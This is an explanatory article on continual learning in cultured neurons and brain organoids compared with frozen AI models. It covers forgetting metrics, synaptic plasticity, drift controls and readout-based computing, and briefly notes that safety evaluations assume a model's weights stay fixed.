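# Continual learning in living neural tissue and other AI systems that keep changing, and how to test and oversee them

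## What continual learning means, and how a living network differs from a frozen model

Continual learning means learning new things one after another throughout a system's working life while keeping the earlier ones. People and animals do this naturally. Most AI models in use today do not, because their developers train them and then freeze them before release, so they don't change with use. A small branch of research uses networks of living neurons on chips that stimulate the cells and record their activity. Nobody can freeze these networks, which change whenever a signal reaches them and also when they are left alone. So far they have managed only simple tasks, such as keeping a simulated pole upright. They are still worth comparing with ordinary AI, because most of the checks that developers and regulators do before a model's release assume that the model won't change.

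### Train, freeze, test, release

An artificial neural network consists of simple computing units joined by connections. Each connection has a weight, a number that sets how strongly one unit influences another. The weights start out random. During training, software feeds the network examples, calculates how far its outputs are from the right ones, and shifts each weight slightly in the direction that reduces the error. After enough repetitions, the outputs become useful. A snapshot of the weights then captures what the model has learned, as the AI publication Transformer explains in *Teaching AI to learn*, and anyone who copies the weights has copied the model. Chatbot developers usually add another round of training based on human ratings so that the model behaves acceptably. They then stop training, so telling the released chatbot that it did a good job doesn't change its weights.

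A frozen model is one whose internal weights no longer change after release. Newer knowledge comes with a new version. In *Deep Continual Learning in the Foundation Model Era*, the record of an October 2025 researchers' seminar, Kanan, Mundt and colleagues write that the prevailing way to take in new data is to retrain from scratch, which they consider unsustainable.

Safety testing depends heavily on the model staying frozen. Suppose a government institute wants to know whether a model could give meaningful help to someone developing a biological weapon. The developer provides the model, experts probe it with increasingly sophisticated requests, and the institute writes a report. Fazl Barez, in the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* (2026), points out that this procedure works only because the model tested is the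 one released. The findings hold until the next version, which has to be tested again. *Continual Learning Requires Evaluating Trajectories*, by Pacchiardi, Paskov and colleagues, splits this reliance on a fixed model into two assumptions, that the model will behave the same way over time and that it will behave the same way for every user. Monitoring after release relies on both assumptions too, because developers calibrate their filters on the version they tested.

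Barez imagines a coding assistant whose weights aren't frozen. They shift a little each time a programmer accepts or rejects a suggestion. After six months, its weights differ from those that passed the tests, even though nobody decided to issue a new version. The test results may have been accurate, but they apply to weights that are no longer in use.

Many chatbots appear to remember their users even though their weights are fixed, because they write notes to a separate store and read them back later. Pacchiardi and colleagues distinguish systems that adapt only within a conversation, systems that keep an external store between conversations, and systems whose parameters change. They reserve the word "frozen" for a system that does none of these things. More commonly, a model with fixed weights is called frozen even if the product around it keeps notes. There is a practical reason to define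 the term by the weights. An operator can delete a harmful document from a store, but nobody yet knows how to reliably remove a harmful pattern from a model's weights.

Researchers are working on models that would cross that line. In October 2026 Google Research described a "sleep" phase in which a language model moves recent information into its long-term weights. Search Engine Journal's *Google's Next Update Won't Touch The Index, And Nobody Will Announce It* stresses that this is research on small open models, with no mention of a product.

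### Three claims in one phrase

Definitions of continual learning differ in emphasis. *Continual Learning and Catastrophic Forgetting* (van de Ven, Soures and Kudithipudi, 2024) defines it as learning step by step from a stream of data whose character keeps changing. *Catastrophic Forgetting in Continual Reinforcement Learning* (2026) defines it more formally: a model learns a series of tasks in turn, retaining all the earlier ones, without access to data from future tasks. *Implications of Continual Learning for LLM Agents*, a series of online essays, requires lasting updates during use, efficient learning of useful things, and no catastrophic loss of existing abilities.

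Each of these definitions combines several claims, which we can call improvement, retention and accumulation. A headline that a system "learns continually" may be based on evidence for only one of them.

Improvement means that the system gets better within a session. A tester can show it by scoring the system, letting it practise, and scoring it again. This is the easiest of the claims to support, but a rising score can still mislead, because the system may have had the ability all along. *Continual Learning Bench*, a set of tests for AI agents, therefore uses a "gain" measure to distinguish what an agent learned through experience from what it could already do. Ordinary chatbots improve in a sense, because after a user corrects a mistake, they often apply the correction for the rest of the conversation. In a system without a memory store, the effect disappears when the conversation ends.

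Retention is how much of the improvement remains after a rest without training. It is nearly guaranteed in software, because saved weights don't change. Living tissue can lose some of the improvement, because its connections keep changing during the rest.

Accumulation means adding new skills without losing old ones. Most people who work on software mean this by continual learning, and ordinary networks fail badly at it.

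A skill has to improve before anyone can test whether it lasts, and it has to last for a while before anyone can test whether learning a second skill destroys it. Improvement alone is therefore very weak evidence that a skill will last or that it will survive learning another. For example, a network that improves quickly one afternoon may have lost the skill by the next morning.

### Forgetting, and how to put a number on it

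Catastrophic forgetting is the sharp loss of an earlier skill when a network trains on a new one. *Gradient Episodic Memory for Continual Learning* (Lopez-Paz and Ranzato, 2017) credits the term to McCloskey and Cohen (1989). The problem persists in today's large language models.

This happens because a network stores all of its skills in the same weights, and standard training methods assume that examples come in random order from one fixed pool. If pictures of cats and cars are mixed together, a weight change that helps with cars but ruins performance on cats is soon corrected when the network trains on another cat picture. If the network trains on all the cats first and all the cars afterwards, the second stage adjusts the weights only to improve performance on cars, with no cat pictures to correct the damage.

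The obvious remedy is to make the weights harder to change, but that also makes it harder for the network to learn anything new. Stability is a network's ability to preserve what it has learned, and plasticity is its ability to change in response to something new. *FIRE* (2026) describes a tradeoff between the two, in which too much stability makes a model rigid and too much plasticity makes it lose past knowledge. Software researchers try to get around this by restricting changes to the weights, revisiting old examples, or giving each task its own part of the network.

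A frozen model is perfectly stable in a sense, since it never forgets anything, but that is not an achievement in continual learning. *Continual Reinforcement Learning Is an Integration Problem* (2026) warns against confusing stability with immutability. It also describes loss of plasticity, a less well-known failure than forgetting, in which the changes left by earlier learning make a system less and less able to learn. A method can look good on forgetting simply because it has stopped learning, and the only way to catch this is to measure forgetting and the ability to learn together, over time.

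Not all forgetting is bad. In the seminar report by Kanan and colleagues, Martin Mundt argues that accumulating knowledge without losing any is not always a realistic goal, because some knowledge goes out of date and a learner has to revise it.

The standard measure of what new learning does to old skills is backward transfer. Lopez-Paz and Ranzato set it out as follows. Train the system on a sequence of T tasks, and after each one test it on all of them. Write R(i, j) for the score on task j just after the system has finished learning task i. Then

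$$\text{BWT} = \frac{1}{T-1}\sum_{i=1}^{T-1}\big(R(T,i) - R(i,i)\big)$$

This measure is the average change in score, over every task except the last, from just after the system learned the task to the final test. A negative result means later learning lowered scores on earlier tasks on balance, and a large negative result is catastrophic forgetting. A positive result means later learning helped with the earlier tasks, which can happen when tasks have something in common.

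Suppose a system scores 80% on skill A just after learning it, but only 50% after learning skill B. With one earlier skill, backward transfer is 50 minus 80, or minus 30 points. The system then learns a third skill, C. Its score on B rises to 76%, from 70% when it had just learned B, while its score on A stays at 50%. Backward transfer is now the average of minus 30 and plus 6, or minus 12 points. The average loss is smaller, although A has not recovered. Anyone who cares about a particular skill, such as a safety behaviour, needs the separate scores as well.

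The measure can go very low. *A Unified and General Framework for Continual Learning* (2024) lists about minus 96 points for a network with no protection against forgetting on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten categories. In an easier version of the test, where the network is told which group of categories each picture belongs to, the score is about minus 46. The network had evidently kept more than the first score reflects but could not use it without the hint, so the amount of forgetting a test shows depends partly on how the test is set up.

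Backward transfer also makes a system that never learned much look good. Suppose guessing would score 50%, and a system reaches 52% on skill A and later drops to 50%. Its backward transfer is minus 2, far better than the minus 30 above, even though it has lost everything it learned. Lopez-Paz and Ranzato therefore report the measure alongside average final accuracy. They also report forward transfer, which compares a system's score on a task it has not yet trained on with an untrained network's score.

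### The living network

A neuron is a cell that takes in signals from other cells along its branches. When enough signals arrive close together, it produces a brief electrical pulse called a spike. The spike travels to the synapses, the junctions between neurons, where it makes the next cell more or less likely to spike. Synapses strengthen and weaken with activity, which is the closest thing in tissue to adjusting a model's weights.

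Living neural tissue only loosely resembles an artificial neural network. In their review *A Computational Perspective on NeuroAI and Synthetic Biological Intelligence*, Patel, Tanveer and colleagues (2025) point out that an artificial network needed five to eight hidden layers to reproduce the input and output of a single human neuron. The review was written partly by staff of Cortical Labs, a company that works in this field. The two kinds of network also learn differently. In most software networks, a program uses the error at the output to compute a correction for every weight. Tissue has no such program, and its synapses change according to their own chemistry and the activity around them. An experimenter can influence that activity from outside but cannot set a chosen synapse to a chosen value.

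Laboratories grow the neurons in two main forms. A culture is a layer of neurons in a dish, usually from stem cells or rodent embryos. An organoid is a small three-dimensional cluster of tissue grown from stem cells, and the ones discussed here resemble part of the brain. Either can sit on an electrode array, a chip whose tiny contacts pick up spikes from nearby cells and send electrical pulses back. These arrays date from the 1970s.

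In a closed loop, the tissue's activity changes something in a task, and the result returns to the tissue as stimulation. In a game, for example, a burst of spikes might move a paddle, and the next stimulation pulses might depend on where the ball has gone. A software encoder turns the state of the game into pulses, and a software decoder turns the recorded spikes into moves.

Unlike a frozen model, a living network has no file of weights, because the electrode array records spikes from some of the cells but does not measure the strength of the synapses between them. Without that file, engineers cannot copy the network to a second dish or restore an earlier version. Patel and colleagues list spontaneous rhythms, rewiring and self-balancing activity among the ordinary properties of biological networks, so the tissue changes to some extent even when no one is training it.

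The brain's ability to learn continually does not guarantee that neurons in a dish will be good at it. According to Transformer, brains divide the work between the hippocampus, which stores new memories quickly in groups of neurons that overlap little, and the neocortex, which changes slowly. Patel and colleagues acknowledge that engineered living networks do not fully reproduce the brain's modular organisation. A dish of neurons lacks most of that organisation, and how much continual learning depends on it remains an open question.

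When living tissue's score rises over an hour, the question is where the change happened. The synapses may have changed, but the decoder may equally have adjusted itself, or the cells may have become more excitable after an hour of pulses, as they would have under any stimulation, useful or not.

Retention is how much of a skill remains after an hour, a day or a week, and loss over time also complicates backward transfer. That measure was designed for software, where only training on other skills can change skill A between the two tests. A living culture can also lose the skill as time passes. In the earlier example, the score on A fell from 80% to 50% after training on B. If a second culture learned A equally well, rested for as long as the first one spent on B, and then scored 60%, roughly 20 of the 30 lost points would have been lost anyway, and only about 10 would be due to training on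 B. This estimate assumes that the two cultures are similar enough to compare.

It is harder still to show that a culture accumulates skills, because testing it means stimulating it, which could change what it has learned. Pacchiardi and colleagues propose suspending a system's learning while evaluators measure it. Evaluators can do this with software, but they have no simple way to do it with a culture. It is an open question whether one culture can hold two skills at once, and whether anyone could check the older skill without changing it.

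## How neurons in a dish change their connections

The synapses in a culture change through several processes that run at once and at very different speeds, and much of this change is unrelated to training. To show that a culture has learned something, an experimenter has to separate the changes caused by training from the rest.

Most neurons in a culture of brain cells are excitatory: they release a chemical called glutamate, which makes the next cell more likely to spike. Around 20% or more are inhibitory and make the next cell less likely to spike, according to *Neural Circuits on a Chip*. Supporting cells called glia grow among the neurons. The strength of an excitatory synapse is the size of the voltage change that one spike in the sending cell causes in the receiving cell. It depends on how much glutamate the sending cell releases and how many receptors the receiving cell has to detect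 it.

### From milliseconds to weeks

The fastest changes last from milliseconds to seconds. Each spike lets calcium into the tip of the sending cell, and the calcium triggers the release of glutamate. If a second spike arrives before the calcium has cleared, more glutamate comes out and the second signal is stronger, which is called short-term facilitation. Rapid firing also uses up the glutamate that is ready for release, so later signals get weaker, which is called short-term depression. Both effects wear off without further stimulation.

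Cultures also show a slower kind of fatigue that is just as reversible. Wagenaar, Pine and Potter (2006), in *Searching for plasticity in dissociated cortical cultures on multi-electrode arrays*, stimulated one electrode once a second for an hour and another once a minute. Responses to the first electrode fell. When the researchers swapped the two rates, those responses soon returned to their original level, and responses to the second electrode fell. Researchers who test a culture straight after training could easily mistake an effect like this for learning.

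Changes that last from minutes to hours depend largely on the receiving cell, which has two main kinds of glutamate receptor. AMPA receptors open as soon as glutamate reaches them, and they carry the ordinary signal. NMDA receptors open fully only if the receiving cell is already active, because at rest a magnesium ion plugs their channel. They therefore let calcium in when both cells are active at nearly the same time. A large, quick rise in calcium leads the receiving cell to add AMPA receptors, which strengthens the synapse (long-term potentiation). A smaller, slower rise leads it to remove some, which weakens the synapse (long-term depression).

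Neurons also adjust their overall activity over hours to days. A cell that has been too quiet adds receptors at all of its synapses, and one that has been too active removes them. In the simplest version of this homeostatic adjustment, the cell multiplies the strength of every synapse by the same factor. Two synapses with strengths of 2 and 1 might become 3 and 1.5, so the first is still twice as strong as the second. Keeping these ratios preserves what the cell had learned, but a decoder calibrated on the old activity might misread the new activity.

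Homeostatic adjustment may explain why cultures burst. Every so often, nearly all the neurons fire together for between a tenth of a second and two seconds, producing thousands of spikes. *Dissociated neuronal cultures as model systems for self-organized prediction* (Yaron, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes a proposal that bursting results from a lack of input. Neurons in a dish receive almost none of the constant signals that neurons in a brain get from other regions and the senses, so they become more sensitive until small fluctuations set off the whole network. If the proposal is right, prolonged weak stimulation should reduce the bursting.

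The slowest process is the growth and loss of synapses, which takes days to weeks. Gu, Cai and colleagues (2024), in *Functional Neural Networks in Human Brain Organoids*, explain that neurons in the developing brain first make too many synapses and then lose the less active ones. Activity in cultures also changes as they develop. Yaron and colleagues show recordings in which neurons that fired more or less independently on day 4 were bursting together by day 16. Wagenaar, Pine and Potter (2006), in *An extremely rich repertoire of bursting patterns*, followed 58 cultures for their first five weeks and found that the initial cell density profoundly affected how activity developed. Organoids mature more slowly, over months. The network therefore changes noticeably during a two-week experiment, even if nobody trains it.

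### The spike-timing rule

Long-term strengthening and weakening depend on the order in which two cells fire. If the sending cell fires just before the receiving cell, it may have helped to cause the second spike, and the synapse gets stronger. If it fires just after, it cannot have helped, and the synapse gets weaker. Neuroscientists call this spike-timing-dependent plasticity. Write Δt for the time of the receiving cell's spike minus the time of the sending cell's spike. The usual formula for the change in strength, Δw, is

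$$\Delta w = \begin{cases} A\,e^{-\Delta t/\tau} & \text{if } \Delta t > 0 \\ -A\,e^{-|\Delta t|/\tau} & \text{if } \Delta t < 0 \end{cases}$$

Here A is the largest change that one pair of spikes can cause, and τ sets how quickly the effect shrinks as the spikes get further apart. Take A = 0.01 and τ = 20 milliseconds, and suppose the sending cell fires 10 milliseconds before the receiving cell. The exponent is −10/20, or −0.5, and e to that power is about 0.61. The synapse's strength therefore rises by about 0.006, or 0.6% if it started at 1. With a gap of 40 milliseconds, it rises by only about 0.001. If the sending cell fires 10 milliseconds after the receiving cell, the strength falls by about 0.006. Real synapses often have different values of A and τ for strengthening and weakening.

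One pair of spikes changes a connection very little, so experimenters repeat the pairing many times. In *Engineering Neuronal Network Connectivity Through Precise and Scalable Electrical Modulation* (2026), Kumar, Bossard and colleagues repeated it 100 times in a culture of rat neurons while measuring the receiving cell's voltage through a fine glass pipette attached to it. The average response to a spike in the sending cell grew by 20%, and they reproduced the result in three more cells. Adding up 100 pairings in the worked example would give an increase of about 60%, but the constants in that example are only illustrative, and synapses cannot keep strengthening indefinitely.

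### How this differs from backpropagation

The usual method for correcting the weights of an artificial network is backpropagation. Working backwards from the output, a program calculates how much the error would rise if a given weight increased slightly, and then moves that weight the other way:

$$w_{\text{new}} = w - \eta\,\frac{\partial E}{\partial w}$$

E is the error and η is the learning rate, a small number that the developer chooses. If increasing the weight would raise the error at a rate of 0.6, and η is 0.01, the weight falls by 0.006.

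That is the same size as the change in the spike-timing example, but the backpropagation update depends on the whole network's error at its task, while the spike-timing update depends on when two cells fired. Suppose a burst of spikes moves a paddle up when the ball is below it. Backpropagation would weaken the connections that contributed to the mistake. The spike-timing rule would strengthen any synapse whose sending cell fired first, just as it would have if the move had been right. Anyone who wants tissue to improve at a task therefore has to arrange the stimulation so that useful changes outnumber harmful ones, or find some other signal of success that reaches the synapses.

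Developers also choose when to run backpropagation, whereas the spike-timing rule applies to every pair of spikes, including those in spontaneous bursts and during tests.

### What makes a change last

In an animal, a newly strengthened synapse usually weakens again within a few hours unless the cell makes new proteins to stabilise it. Within minutes, strong activity switches on a set of genes called immediate early genes, which help start this process. If a drug blocks protein production around the time of learning, the animal can often perform a new task shortly afterwards but not the next day.

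Neurons in a dish have this machinery. In *Human neural organoid microphysiological systems show the building blocks*, Alam El Din, Moenkemoeller and colleagues (2025) found that several immediate early genes became more active as their organoids matured. When they added a drug that makes neurons fire more, two of these genes, NPAS4 and FOS, were significantly more active two hours later. So the organoids can begin the process, but the team did not follow any synapse to see whether it stayed stronger.

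*Electrophysiological development and functional plasticity in dissociated human cerebral organoids* (2026) gives some idea of how long such effects last. The researchers broke up human organoids, grew the cells as cultures and applied a chemical treatment that imitates long-term potentiation. Firing dropped at first, but three hours after the treatment it was above its starting level. The effect was largest between 6 and 24 hours and then diminished. But the treatment reached the whole dish at once, so the cultures could not have stored anything specific this way.

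Animals also have signals that influence which changes last. Neurons deep in the brain release dopamine when something is unexpectedly rewarding or new, which makes changes more likely to last in synapses that were active shortly before. Noradrenaline and other modulators have related effects. This could supply the signal of success that the spike-timing rule lacks. A culture made from cortex normally has no dopamine neurons, because their cell bodies are in other parts of the brain. Wagenaar and colleagues suggest that cultures are hard to change partly because they develop without modulators. The organoids of Alam El Din and colleagues do contain dopamine neurons, and drug tests suggested that some were active. However, nothing in the dish makes those neurons fire when the organoid does well unless an experimenter builds such a link.

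Sleep also contributes. When a rat runs through a maze, cells in its hippocampus fire in a particular order, and during later sleep they repeat the sequence much faster. Rats learn more slowly if experimenters interrupt this replay. Replay is also a leading explanation of how memories pass from the fast-learning hippocampus to the slower neocortex. A dish of cortical cells has no hippocampus and no cycle of sleep and waking. Its cells do fire in bursts, but Wagenaar and colleagues suspect that these may quickly reverse new changes instead of reinforcing them. Alam El Din and colleagues say that studying memory properly will require joining cortex-like organoids to hippocampus-like ones.

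So neurons in a dish can strengthen a synapse and start to stabilise it, but they have little or no way to select which changes to keep or to rehearse them afterwards. This is another reason to expect learning in a dish to fade.

### Telling induced change from drift

Suppose a culture's response to a test pulse drifts up or down by 20% from one hour to the next. An experimenter measures the response 100 times, trains the culture, then measures the response another 100 times and finds that the average has risen by 15%. Because the readings within each hour were close together, the rise is highly significant by an ordinary statistical test. The culture did change, but the same test might have shown an equally significant change between any two hours without training.

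By the early 2000s, several groups had reported that strong stimulation could change cultures in lasting ways. Wagenaar and colleagues tried to reproduce this with a control for drift. They ran 112 experiments on 18 cultures of rat cortex, grown from four batches of tissue. Each experiment had a control hour, a baseline hour, a period of strong stimulation and then another hour of recording. The researchers measured drift as the change from the control hour to the baseline hour. They counted a change across the stimulation as induced only if it was larger than the drift.

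They first looked for changes in spontaneous bursting. Only one of 28 experiments showed a significantly larger change after stimulation than before it. At the usual 5% threshold, chance alone would produce one or two.

They next sent test pulses to each of 59 electrodes and recorded the responses at 58, which gave a map of about 3,400 connections. After stimulation, the responses to some electrodes had increased across the whole array and the responses to others had decreased, much as a Japanese group had reported in 1999. But the same kind of pattern appeared between the control and baseline hours, when there had been no such stimulation.

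Bursts turned out to be the explanation. A test pulse usually produced between 10 and 100 spikes across the array, but one that set off a burst could produce more than 500. Each electrode received only 20 test pulses an hour, so if four of them set off bursts in one hour and five did in the next, the average response rose at every recording site at once, even if no synapse had changed. The 1999 study had no separate control hour, so nobody can check how much of its result came from this variation in bursts. Wagenaar and colleagues doubt that it explains the whole result, because the changes in the 1999 study also depended on how similar the responses to the two electrodes were, while the changes they measured did not.

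One test did work. The researchers chose pairs of electrodes that both produced responses at the same recording sites, and repeatedly stimulated one slightly before the other. In one version of this protocol, responses to the leading electrode increased and responses to the trailing electrode decreased, as the spike-timing rule predicts. The changes were larger than drift could account for, and a general drift of the culture would not be expected to push responses to the two electrodes in opposite directions.

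The original 2006 paper, including its abstract, misidentified the version that worked. It credited a method that used background electrical pulses to prevent bursts, and concluded that controlling bursts was the key. Wagenaar, Pine and Potter (2007) explained in *Correction* that they had confused the codes of two datasets. The successful version had used extra magnesium in the fluid to suppress bursts, with 5 milliseconds between the two pulses. They withdrew the paragraph about burst control.

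The corrected result is harder to interpret. Magnesium blocks NMDA receptors, so adding it should if anything make long-term change less likely. The same pattern of pulses had failed in ordinary fluid and with electrical burst control, but the cultures in those experiments were 13 to 16 days old. The cultures in which it worked were 25 to 28 days old, so age could matter as much as magnesium. The result also rests on 167 pairs of electrodes from only eight experiments on four cultures, and pairs from the same culture are not independent.

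The many negative results do not prove that the synapses had stayed the same. A comparison with drift can only detect changes larger than the drift, so smaller ones could have gone unnoticed. It also assumes that cultures drift about as much in one hour as in the next. In some of the burst experiments with added magnesium, the cultures drifted more before the stimulation than they changed from before it to after it, possibly because the magnesium was wearing off. In 2015, *In Vitro Studies of Neuronal Networks and Synaptic Plasticity*, a review of two decades of such work, still described it as controversial whether cultures can learn, partly because their behaviour does not stay constant.

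### Newer tests

Alam El Din and colleagues, some of whom work at Cortical Labs, looked for lasting change in human organoids about 14 weeks old. They used ten wells, each with four or five organoids on a dense electrode array. In each well they picked one neuron and stimulated it through 32 electrodes with theta bursts, which are short groups of pulses in a rhythm that strengthens synapses in brain slices. They did this four times, 13 minutes apart.

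Seven of the ten wells responded, and the other three had been less active from the start. In the seven, activity rose within milliseconds of the pulses, and more sites were active together after each round than before it. Between one and three hours later, the network as a whole did not differ consistently from its state before stimulation.

The claim of longer-lasting change therefore depends on individual units, which are sets of spikes that software attributes to one neuron. Some units fired steadily more or steadily less over the three hours after stimulation. The published totals for the seven wells add up to 51 such units out of 737, or about 7%, of which 16 increased their firing and 35 decreased it. (The counts for two wells do not add up to their stated totals, but the discrepancy is too small to affect the percentage.) For comparison, the team analysed one recording without stimulation,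 in which one of 40 units changed, and treated this as the level of background noise.

One recording is too little to establish a noise level. If 7% of units drifted like this without stimulation, more than a fifth of 40-unit samples would still contain no more than one such unit. The study is good evidence that organoids have the molecular parts for plasticity and respond briefly to stimulation. It is weak evidence for changes lasting three hours, and it did not test learning, because the organoids had no task.

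A stronger approach is to measure drift in the same network during the same period. Kumar and colleagues did this with an array of 26,400 electrodes. They chose pairs of sites that already seemed to be connected, and stimulated one site a few milliseconds before or after the other. For each pair, they measured how soon and how often the second site fired after a spike at the first. They compared the change at each stimulated pair with the changes at dozens of unstimulated pairs in the same dish, which would also have shifted if the whole network had drifted.

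In rat cultures, 87 of 227 stimulated pairs (38%) changed significantly. In control experiments, such as stimulating only the second site, one of 36 did. At the threshold the researchers used, chance alone would produce about 11 changes in 227 pairs, so most of the 87 are probably real. In selected pairs that the researchers followed for longer, the effects lasted at least 90 minutes.

The measure is still indirect. Wang, Gordon and colleagues (2025) point out in *From microelectrode arrays to all-optical and multimodal neural interfaces* that electrode arrays miss voltage changes too small to cause a spike, cannot easily distinguish excitatory from inhibitory cells, and deliver current that spreads beyond its target. A site that fires sooner after its partner may have a stronger synapse, or the cells around it may have become more excitable. When Kumar and colleagues tried their measure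 on simulated networks, where they knew which synapses had changed, it detected about 70% of the changes and was reliable only for changes larger than roughly 20 to 30%. The direct voltage measurements in four cells show that the pairing can change real synapses, but the researchers could not repeat them for hundreds of pairs.

Experimenters can change a chosen connection in a dish fairly often, but they cannot yet reliably control whether it gets stronger or weaker. Firing the second site before the first generally weakened the connection, as the spike-timing rule predicts. Firing the first site before the second should have strengthened it, but often weakened it instead. Each site covers several neurons, and each neuron receives signals from many others, so a pulse that strengthens one synapse may weaken another on the same route.

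## How tissue is connected to a task, and which part of the system learns

In many systems, some of the software that connects a culture to its task can learn too. To find out whether the neurons learned anything, an experimenter has to look at each part separately.

### The loop, part by part

Zhou, Tanneberg and colleagues (2026), in *Embodied Neurocomputation*, write the path from task to action as three functions, one inside another:

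$$y_t = d\big(b(e(x_t;\theta_e);\theta_{b,t});\theta_d\big)$$

Here x is information about the task at step t, such as the direction of a target. The encoder is e, the tissue is b, the decoder is d, and y is the resulting action. Each θ stands for the settings of one part. Only the tissue's settings carry a t, because the encoder and decoder stay the same throughout a trial. The tissue's settings change like this:

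$$\theta_{b,t+1} = g(i_t;\theta_{b,t})$$

The function g stands for all the biological processes that alter cells and synapses, and i is whatever acts on the tissue at that step. This may be feedback (extra stimulation that depends on the score), the tissue's own recent activity, or nothing, if the change is spontaneous. Nobody knows g in detail, so the formula is mostly a label.

The software can be very simple. Zhou and colleagues tested their scheme on a small navigation game, in which a sensor reads −1 if the target is to the left, 0 if it is straight ahead and +1 if it is to the right or behind. Their encoder converts the reading into a pulse rate:

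$$F(x) = F_{\min} + (F_{\max}-F_{\min})\,\frac{x-x_{\min}}{x_{\max}-x_{\min}}$$

If the lowest rate is 4 pulses a second and the highest is 40, the three readings become 4, 22 and 40 pulses a second. The decoder counts spikes in three areas of the chip, one for each possible move, and compares each count with that area's usual activity. It would choose the move for an area that has 24 spikes and normally has 16 over the move for an area that has its normal 30. The tissue then receives feedback pulses, in regular bursts after a good move and at random after a bad one.

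This encoder and decoder cannot improve during a trial. The team chose the encoder's settings by trying 1,296 combinations in earlier trials, a slower adjustment made outside the loop. In other systems, the encoder or decoder is an artificial neural network, and a program adjusts its weights while the tissue is connected. Every θ in the equation would then need a t, and a better score could come from the encoder, the tissue or the decoder.

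### The CL1

Laboratories used to build this kind of set-up themselves. Cortical Labs now sells one, the CL1, which combines the electrode array, electronics and life support in a single machine. When Tom's Hardware covered its launch in 2025, the first units were due to ship that June. HotHardware's *A Petri Dish Of Human Brain Neurons* gives the price as $35,000.

Technicians turn skin or blood cells from adult donors into stem cells, and then into neurons. Zhou and colleagues put up to 200,000 neurons on each chip and let them mature there for 60 days before testing them. *Evaluating Encoding Strategies for Closed-Loop Classification in Biological Neural Networks* (2026) describes larger CL1 cultures, of about 800,000 neurons. The array has 64 electrodes. The machine reserves five of them and leaves 59 for the user, according to the documentation for DOOM Neuron, a project that connects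 the CL1 to a video game. The paper on encoding strategies gives the usable number as 60. Either way, there are thousands of neurons for every electrode, so a user can observe and control the culture only coarsely.

A pump can replace the fluid that feeds the cells, but with some cultures Zhou and colleagues used the CL1 only as a small incubator and changed the fluid by hand every day. The user writes a Python program to set the strength, rate and length of the pulses, and receives a list of spikes, each with a time and an electrode number. Cortical Labs also supplies a simulator that produces random spikes or replays recorded ones. Customers can run their programs remotely on machines in Melbourne through a service called the Cortical Cloud.

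In March 2026 the company unveiled what it calls its first biological data centre, also in Melbourne, and said it was building a second in Singapore with DayOne Data Centers. Bloomberg Law's *Human Brain Cells Run New Data Centers in Singapore, Melbourne* (2026) describes both as small, and the technology as years or decades away from competing with ordinary computing. A power survey by Zhou and colleagues covered 67 CL1 units over two days and found a median consumption of 22.7 watts. That figure excludes any separate computer that runs the task, which can be a powerful one. For now the CL1 is a research tool, and the company runs dozens of them in its own service.

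### Computing with tissue that need not learn

Much of the published work on computing with living neurons uses reservoir computing. The experimenter trains only a software readout of the network's natural response to inputs, so the method works even if the tissue never learns.

It works in four steps. The experimenter sends in an input whose correct answer is known, and records the response at many electrodes as a list of numbers, v. After many such examples, a program looks for a table of weights, W, that turns each response into the right answer, y. A common way to choose W is to minimise

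$$\sum_n \lVert y_n - W v_n\rVert^2 + \lambda\lVert W\rVert^2$$

The first term sums the squared errors over all the examples. The second, scaled by a λ that the experimenter chooses, keeps the weights small so that the readout doesn't fit noise. The experimenter then fixes W and tests it on new inputs.

The tissue can still help with the task even if it doesn't learn. Suppose the task is to detect when exactly one of two inputs, A and B, is on. No weighted sum of A and B can do this, because any weights that give the right answer for A alone and for B alone give too high an answer when both are on. But suppose one site in the tissue fires if either input is on, and another fires only if both are. Subtracting the second site's activity from the first's gives 1 for A alone, 1 for B alone and 0 for both. The tissue's existing wiring lets the readout solve a problem it could not solve from A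 and B directly, and the tissue need not change.

Plasticity is a problem for this method because the readout is fitted to the responses that the tissue gave during training. In *Computing with Living Neurons*, Kim, Dou and colleagues (2026) measured how quickly the fit decays. They grew motor neurons from mouse stem cells that they had modified to respond to blue light, so they could send inputs as flashes and record the responses through 128 electrodes. The ten different inputs ranged from one to ten flashes in just under a second. The researchers made 3,600 presentations in random order over an hour, trained a readout to recognise each of the ten inputs, and then tested it without further training for the next 12 hours.

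Guessing would score 10%. The most suitable cultures, which burst about once a second with other spikes in between, averaged about 80% at first. The best samples of any type came close to 95%. Accuracy fell markedly in all the cultures after the first hour or two, and by about four hours the responses to different inputs had become too similar to tell apart. The researchers do not know why, but they list tired synapses, plasticity and damage from overstimulation among the likely causes.

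They slowed the decline with chaos control, a technique that uses small, regular nudges to keep an unstable system close to a repeating pattern. Here the nudge was a background light, a tenth as intense as the input flashes, that rose and fell once a second and lined the bursts up with the inputs. Cultures stayed above 60% accuracy for up to about 3.5 times as long, or roughly six hours, and at five hours their accuracy was about 2.5 times that of cultures without the light. After six hours the benefit faded because the cultures gradually stopped responding to rapid flashes. The light kept the tissue's responses consistent but did not train it. The learning was stored in the readout, a table of numbers, and the team could even adapt one readout for use with a different culture.

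A readout can also do well because the encoder has already largely separated the inputs. In *Encoding tactile stimuli for Braille recognition with organoids*, Liu, Philamore and Ward-Cherrier (2026) of the University of Bristol used human organoids remotely through the Neuroplatform, a service of the company FinalSpark. A robot arm slid a touch sensor across the 26 letters in raised Braille, ten times at each of five depths, for a total of 1,300 recordings. A fixed encoder divided the sensor's surface into eight regions and converted each region's activity into pulses at one of the organoid's eight electrodes. For example, more contact produced more pulses, and longer contact made the pulses longer. A standard classifier then learned to identify the letter from the number of spikes at each electrode over the next half second.

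Accuracy averaged 61% with one organoid and reached 83% when the classifier used three, compared with just under 4% for guessing. But the classifier scored 82% when the researchers left the organoids out and gave it the pulse settings directly. The encoder had already put the letters into a form that an ordinary classifier could use. One organoid lost some of that information, while three together preserved about as much as the pulses contained.

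Liu and colleagues argue that the organoids did make the system more resistant to noise. When they corrupted half of the channels in four ways, the three-organoid system scored between 68% and 83%, and the classifier that used the pulse settings scored between 55% and 67%. In the organoid version, though, they added the noise to the spike counts after recording, so the organoids always received clean pulses. That version also gave the classifier three responses to every letter, while the comparison gave it only one set of pulse settings. The result shows that extra recordings help when some channels fail, but not that organoids can clean up a noisy input. The researchers say their experiment studies encoding and decoding and does not directly test learning or long-term plasticity. The organoids received no feedback about whether an answer was right.

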